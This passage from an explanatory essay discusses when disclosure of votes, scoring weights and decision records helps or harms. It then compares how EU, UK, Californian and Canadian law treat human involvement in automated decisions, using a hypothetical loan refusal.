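When votes are visible, voters face pressure from people who can reward or punish them. Before 1958, Chilean parties printed their own ballot papers, so landlords could see how their workers voted. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in 2008 that after Chile introduced a secret ballot, support for right-wing parties fell most in places where many farm workers depended on a landlord. Those workers' votes had been worse evidence of what they wanted when landlords could see them.

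A secret ballot also has to stop voters from proving how they voted, or they could sell their votes. In 2019, Buterin proposed a voting system in which people can secretly replace an earlier vote, so a buyer can't tell whether the vote they saw will count.

Disclosing only whether people voted, and not how, can instead raise turnout. In a 2006 experiment in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter listing who in the neighbourhood had voted before, and promised an updated list after the election. Turnout was about 38%, compared with 30% among households that got no letter. A city could similarly publish how many people on each street answered its road-safety survey. If it published the answers, some residents would say they were willing to pay more for safety in order to look caring.

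### Gaming published weights

When people know what affects a score, some will try to change the score without changing what it is meant to measure. Until 2002, liver patients in intensive care got priority for a transplant. Jason Snyder found in 2010 that hospitals put far fewer of these patients in intensive care once the priority ended, especially in areas where several transplant centres competed. Some hospitals had apparently used intensive care to move their patients up the list.

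Keeping the weights secret wouldn't have helped for long. Researchers estimated the hidden weights in the old lung allocation rules from records of past rankings. A large hospital could do something similar, but a patient who has only their own case could not. It is better to publish the weights, prefer facts that are hard to manipulate, such as height and blood type, and keep secret which cases an auditor will check.

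People could also game the exercise that sets the weights. Alcorn presented one set of results in which six groups counted equally. Hospital professionals and patients made up three quarters of the participants, so the other four groups had about a dozen members each on average. A dozen organised people could therefore dominate a sixth of the result. Randomly sampling each group would make this harder than openly inviting people to take part.

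### Who should be visible?

In most of these cases, the value of disclosure depends on what the audience can do with the information. Patients who learn why a coordinator skipped them can challenge the decision, and voters who know which officials chose a formula can remove them. But nobody needs to hold Hana to account for wanting a course, and a seller who learns how much she wants it can only use that against her. So whether a choice gives someone power over others is a better test for disclosure than whether it is important or interesting. The totals of people's answers still have to be public, or nobody could check that officials used them correctly.

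By this rule, the transplant network should disclose more about its board. The summary of the November 2025 meeting lists who attended and the result, 30 to 2, but not how each member voted. The board was deciding who would get lungs, so patients have a good claim to know. The 196 people who compared criteria had far less influence, so publishing their answers by group was enough.

Jurors are a harder case, because they have power over others but may need protection from them. Courts usually publish a jury's verdict and keep its discussions secret, since a juror who fears revenge may not vote honestly. The jurors who divide money among software projects need a different compromise, because one extreme answer moved a large share of the money in an earlier round. Applicants should be able to see every comparison. The organisers could publish the comparisons under code numbers, along with any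 conflicts of interest, and give the jurors' names only to an auditor. They should name the members of the committee that decides which comparisons count, because its three members have more power and are harder to keep anonymous.

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust whoever collects the answers. In his February 2026 proposal for personal AI agents, Buterin suggested processing private information with methods such as multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result without any of them seeing the inputs. Suppose three residents would pay $80, $40 and $120 for safer roads. Each splits their figure into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each of two computers.

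| | First computer | Second computer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 530 | −450 | 80 |
| Resident 2 | −210 | 250 | 40 |
| Resident 3 | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Total | 395 | −155 | 240 |

Each computer publishes only its total, and the two totals add up to $240. Neither computer can work out any resident's answer unless the two computers share their parts, so different organisations should run them. The method can't detect dishonest answers or someone standing behind a resident as she types.

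Publishing only a total also can't protect people if the group is too small. The first two residents can subtract their $80 and $40 from the total and learn that the third said $120. The city should set a minimum group size before it publishes a total, and avoid publishing totals for groups that differ by one person.

Transplant officials face the same difficulty. HRSA keeps its detailed monthly reports on each procurement organisation private, because an organisation might transplant only one liver in a month and the figures could identify the patient. But patients also need to check how the new lung weights are working, and in June 2026 the public dashboard still couldn't show how often patients were skipped for each organ, according to OPTN (2026). The hypothetical organisation in HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* places 84 sets of lungs a year, or seven a month. Annual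 lung figures would hide individual patients much better than monthly ones, and would still show whether the organisation skips people unusually often.

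## What do current laws require?

Privacy law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California mainly restricts decisions that software makes alone, and most of those restrictions end once a person plays a real part in the decision. Canada's rules for its federal government also apply when software only helps someone decide, and the EU's AI Act will too for high-risk systems from December 2027. None of these laws expressly requires a lender to tell applicants its decision threshold or how often its staff override the software. As of December 2026, the EU hasn't amended its main article on automated decisions, while the UK has replaced its version.

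### One refusal, made in two ways

Suppose Maya, a self-employed baker, applies for a loan of 10,000 (in euros, pounds or dollars) to buy an oven. The lender would earn 800 if she repaid and lose 9,200 if she didn't, so it refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 800 ÷ (800 + 9,200), or 8%. Its software estimates Maya's chance of default at 9%. In the first version, the software sends her a refusal within seconds. In the second, a clerk sees the score and approves the refusal before it goes out.

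The threshold reflects only the lender's gains and losses, not what the oven is worth to Maya. She therefore has reason to ask who chose the threshold and why, as well as how the software scored her.

### The EU's Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. Maya's lender would therefore need one of these exceptions to let software alone refuse her. If it relied on the contract or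 her consent, it would also have to let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

A clerk's approval doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A clerk who spends 20 seconds looking at a score would fail that test. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of some drivers was little more than symbolic.

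In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two legal grounds, Article 22 and the duty to inform people when collecting their data. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

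Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice apply directly to credit. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The Court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects.

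So if Maya's score came from an outside agency and the clerk nearly always followed it, the agency would be making an automated decision even though the clerk signed the refusal. The Court didn't define how heavily the lender must rely on the score. It also didn't rule on scores a lender produces itself, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a clerk who always follows them.

In the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a woman couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. For example, the lender could tell Maya that it would have approved her loan if her yearly income had been €2,000 higher. She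 would then know what the threshold meant for her without knowing that it was 8%. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. Under the current guidelines, a lender has trouble showing that automation is necessary if it could use a less intrusive method.

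The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have rejected the first change and kept the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of changes to Article 22's structure. But the introduction to a June draft of the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still states that a company may automate a decision that a person could have made.

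The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions adopt a final text.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act's duties for such software were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, to 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendment in June.

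Once the duties apply, Maya's lender will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The software's design must let them disregard or reverse a result, stop the software, and stay aware of their tendency to over-trust it. These duties don't require a person to approve each decision, so the software could still refuse Maya by itself if Article 22 allowed it.

The system must also log events automatically, and the lender must keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act only requires logs to identify the people who checked a result when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. In most uses of that technology, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a loan, the log could record Maya's score without the clerk's name or reasons.

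If Maya thought the refusal harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she could also ask for an explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, it covers decisions that a person makes with the software's help. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, so adding a clerk to the process wouldn't free the lender from these duties.

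### The UK's new test

The UK has replaced Article 22, which it inherited from the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The British regulator described the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy).

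Maya's British lender therefore now needs only an ordinary legal basis for using her data, such as a legitimate business interest, instead of one of the three exceptions. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as her medical history. Under Article 22C in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the lender must tell her about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

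These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The new articles don't fully define this phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. According to the legal directory Chambers, which discusses the rule for employers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A manager who looks at Maya's case only after she complains may provide a safeguard, but the original refusal was still automated.

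Ministers can also make regulations, if Parliament approves, that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to decide whether a clerk's click is enough involvement in a lending decision.

The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March. Its accompanying assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the human-involvement test inconsistently. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September. It still has to produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Privacy Laws & Business previewed in its *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

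### An entry in the UK register

Separately from the Act, British government policy requires central departments to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Departments fill in a standard template, which includes a description of human decisions and review.

One entry describes a Food Standards Agency tool that predicts the hygiene ratings of food businesses so that councils can inspect the riskiest ones first. The agency states that the tool doesn't replace the official rating, which always comes from a council officer's inspection. But the tool mainly affects the order of inspections. If it wrongly predicts a good rating for a dirty kitchen, the officer may arrive months late, and careful judgement during the inspection can't undo the delay. Readers would need to know how often councils depart from the suggested order to assess the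 role of human judgement, but the template doesn't include that figure.

### California's three conditions

California has the most precise test of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if she meets three conditions:

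1. She knows how to interpret and use the software's output.
2. She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A clerk who sees only Maya's score fails the second condition. A clerk who reads her accounts but needs a manager's permission to approve the loan fails the third.

If nobody meets the conditions, the lender must tell Maya beforehand why it uses the software and how the software works. It must also let her opt out or let her appeal to a person who can overturn the refusal. She can later ask about the software's logic and how the lender used the output in her case, though the lender can withhold trade secrets. The lender has none of these duties if the clerk meets all three conditions.

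Many household loans fall outside the California rules because a federal law on financial privacy covers the data. That law doesn't cover loans for business purposes, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply to Maya's oven loan. US federal law also entitles her to the main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or software made the decision, although as a business borrower she may have to request them.

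### Canada's levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not private banks, so suppose Maya applies to a federal loan programme instead. Because the directive covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, adding a clerk doesn't exempt the system.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire about the system's likely effects and publishes the results. The score places the system at one of four levels, from little impact at Level I to very high and irreversible impact at Level IV. Software may make the decision alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

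The questionnaire also gives points for safeguards, which can lower the level. Suppose the loan system gets 55% of the available impact points, which would put it at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it can reduce the impact score by 15%, to about 47%, which is Level II. At that level, a person no longer has to make the final decision. The department can earn some of the safeguard points by promising to log human overrides of the system, which could help it avoid the requirement for a human final decision. Lowering the level is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the score depends largely on the department's own description of them.

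### What the clerk changes

| | Software alone | Clerk who only clicks | Clerk who really reviews the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Lender needs an exception and must explain; human review on request in most cases | Same | These duties end |
| EU, AI Act from December 2027 | Oversight, logs and an explanation on request | Same | Same |
| UK | Allowed, with four safeguards | Same | The safeguards end |
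| California | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal | Same | These duties end |
| Canada, federal lender | Allowed at Levels I and II only | Directive still applies; unclear if this is enough at Levels III and IV | Directive still applies; satisfies the rule for Levels III and IV |

Maya can have fewer rights if a person properly reviews her application before it is refused. In the UK, she can respond to a refusal made by software alone and have a person reconsider it. She loses those specific rights if a clerk has already studied her file, even if the clerk never spoke to her, so she might have preferred an automated refusal followed by a conversation. The EU has partly closed this gap for household borrowing with a consumer credit directive that applies from November 2026. It lets people request human review whenever automated processing played a part in assessing their credit.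 Maya doesn't benefit because her loan is for her business.

The legal tests also concern what a reviewer can do, not how well she does it. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, sets a higher standard by defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions. Most of the bail judges who made decisions less accurate by overriding an algorithm would fail to meet this standard, even though they would pass the legal tests.

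The Supervisor wrote the paper as practical guidance, not legal interpretation, and most of it concerns mistaken assumptions about oversight. A decision can still be automated even if a person supervises it, and the Supervisor would have organisations treat a system as if it acted alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Reviewers may also lack the power to disagree. In Poland, job centre advisers could formally override software that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. California's third condition might catch a manager's outright ban, but it would be harder to apply to an adviser who was only afraid of getting into trouble.

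### Goal, threshold and override

| | Goal | Threshold | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK privacy law | Purpose of using the data | Not expressly | No count |
| EU, AI Act | Intended purpose, in instructions to the lender | Not expressly | Must be possible; no public count |
| California | Specific purpose of the software | Not expressly; trade secrets exempt | No count |
| Canada, federal lender | Reasons for automating, in the published assessment | Criteria for the decision; not expressly the cut-off | Whether the department logs them; no count |

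Lenders usually disclose purposes that are too broad to reveal much about their goals. "To assess credit risk" doesn't tell Maya that the lender chose its threshold to maximise its own profit. An auditor would need a much fuller record of goals, thresholds and overrides than any of these laws makes a lender publish.

Override counts would be especially useful because the legal duties depend on whether the clerk's involvement is real. Suppose a careful clerk would change 1 refusal in 100. The chance that she would change none in 400 is only about 2%, so a lender with no overrides in 400 refusals should have to explain why. The software might be very accurate, which the regulator could check by having someone else review a sample. European and British regulators can already demand such records during an investigation, but applicants have no general right to see the totals.

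These laws would barely affect the road barrier decision. The privacy laws cover only decisions about individuals, and this isn't one. The UK register covers a wider range of tools, but city councils don't have to use it. Residents who wanted to see how the city used their $80, or how often the engineer overrode the software, would mostly have to rely on freedom-of-information law or on the council's own rules.
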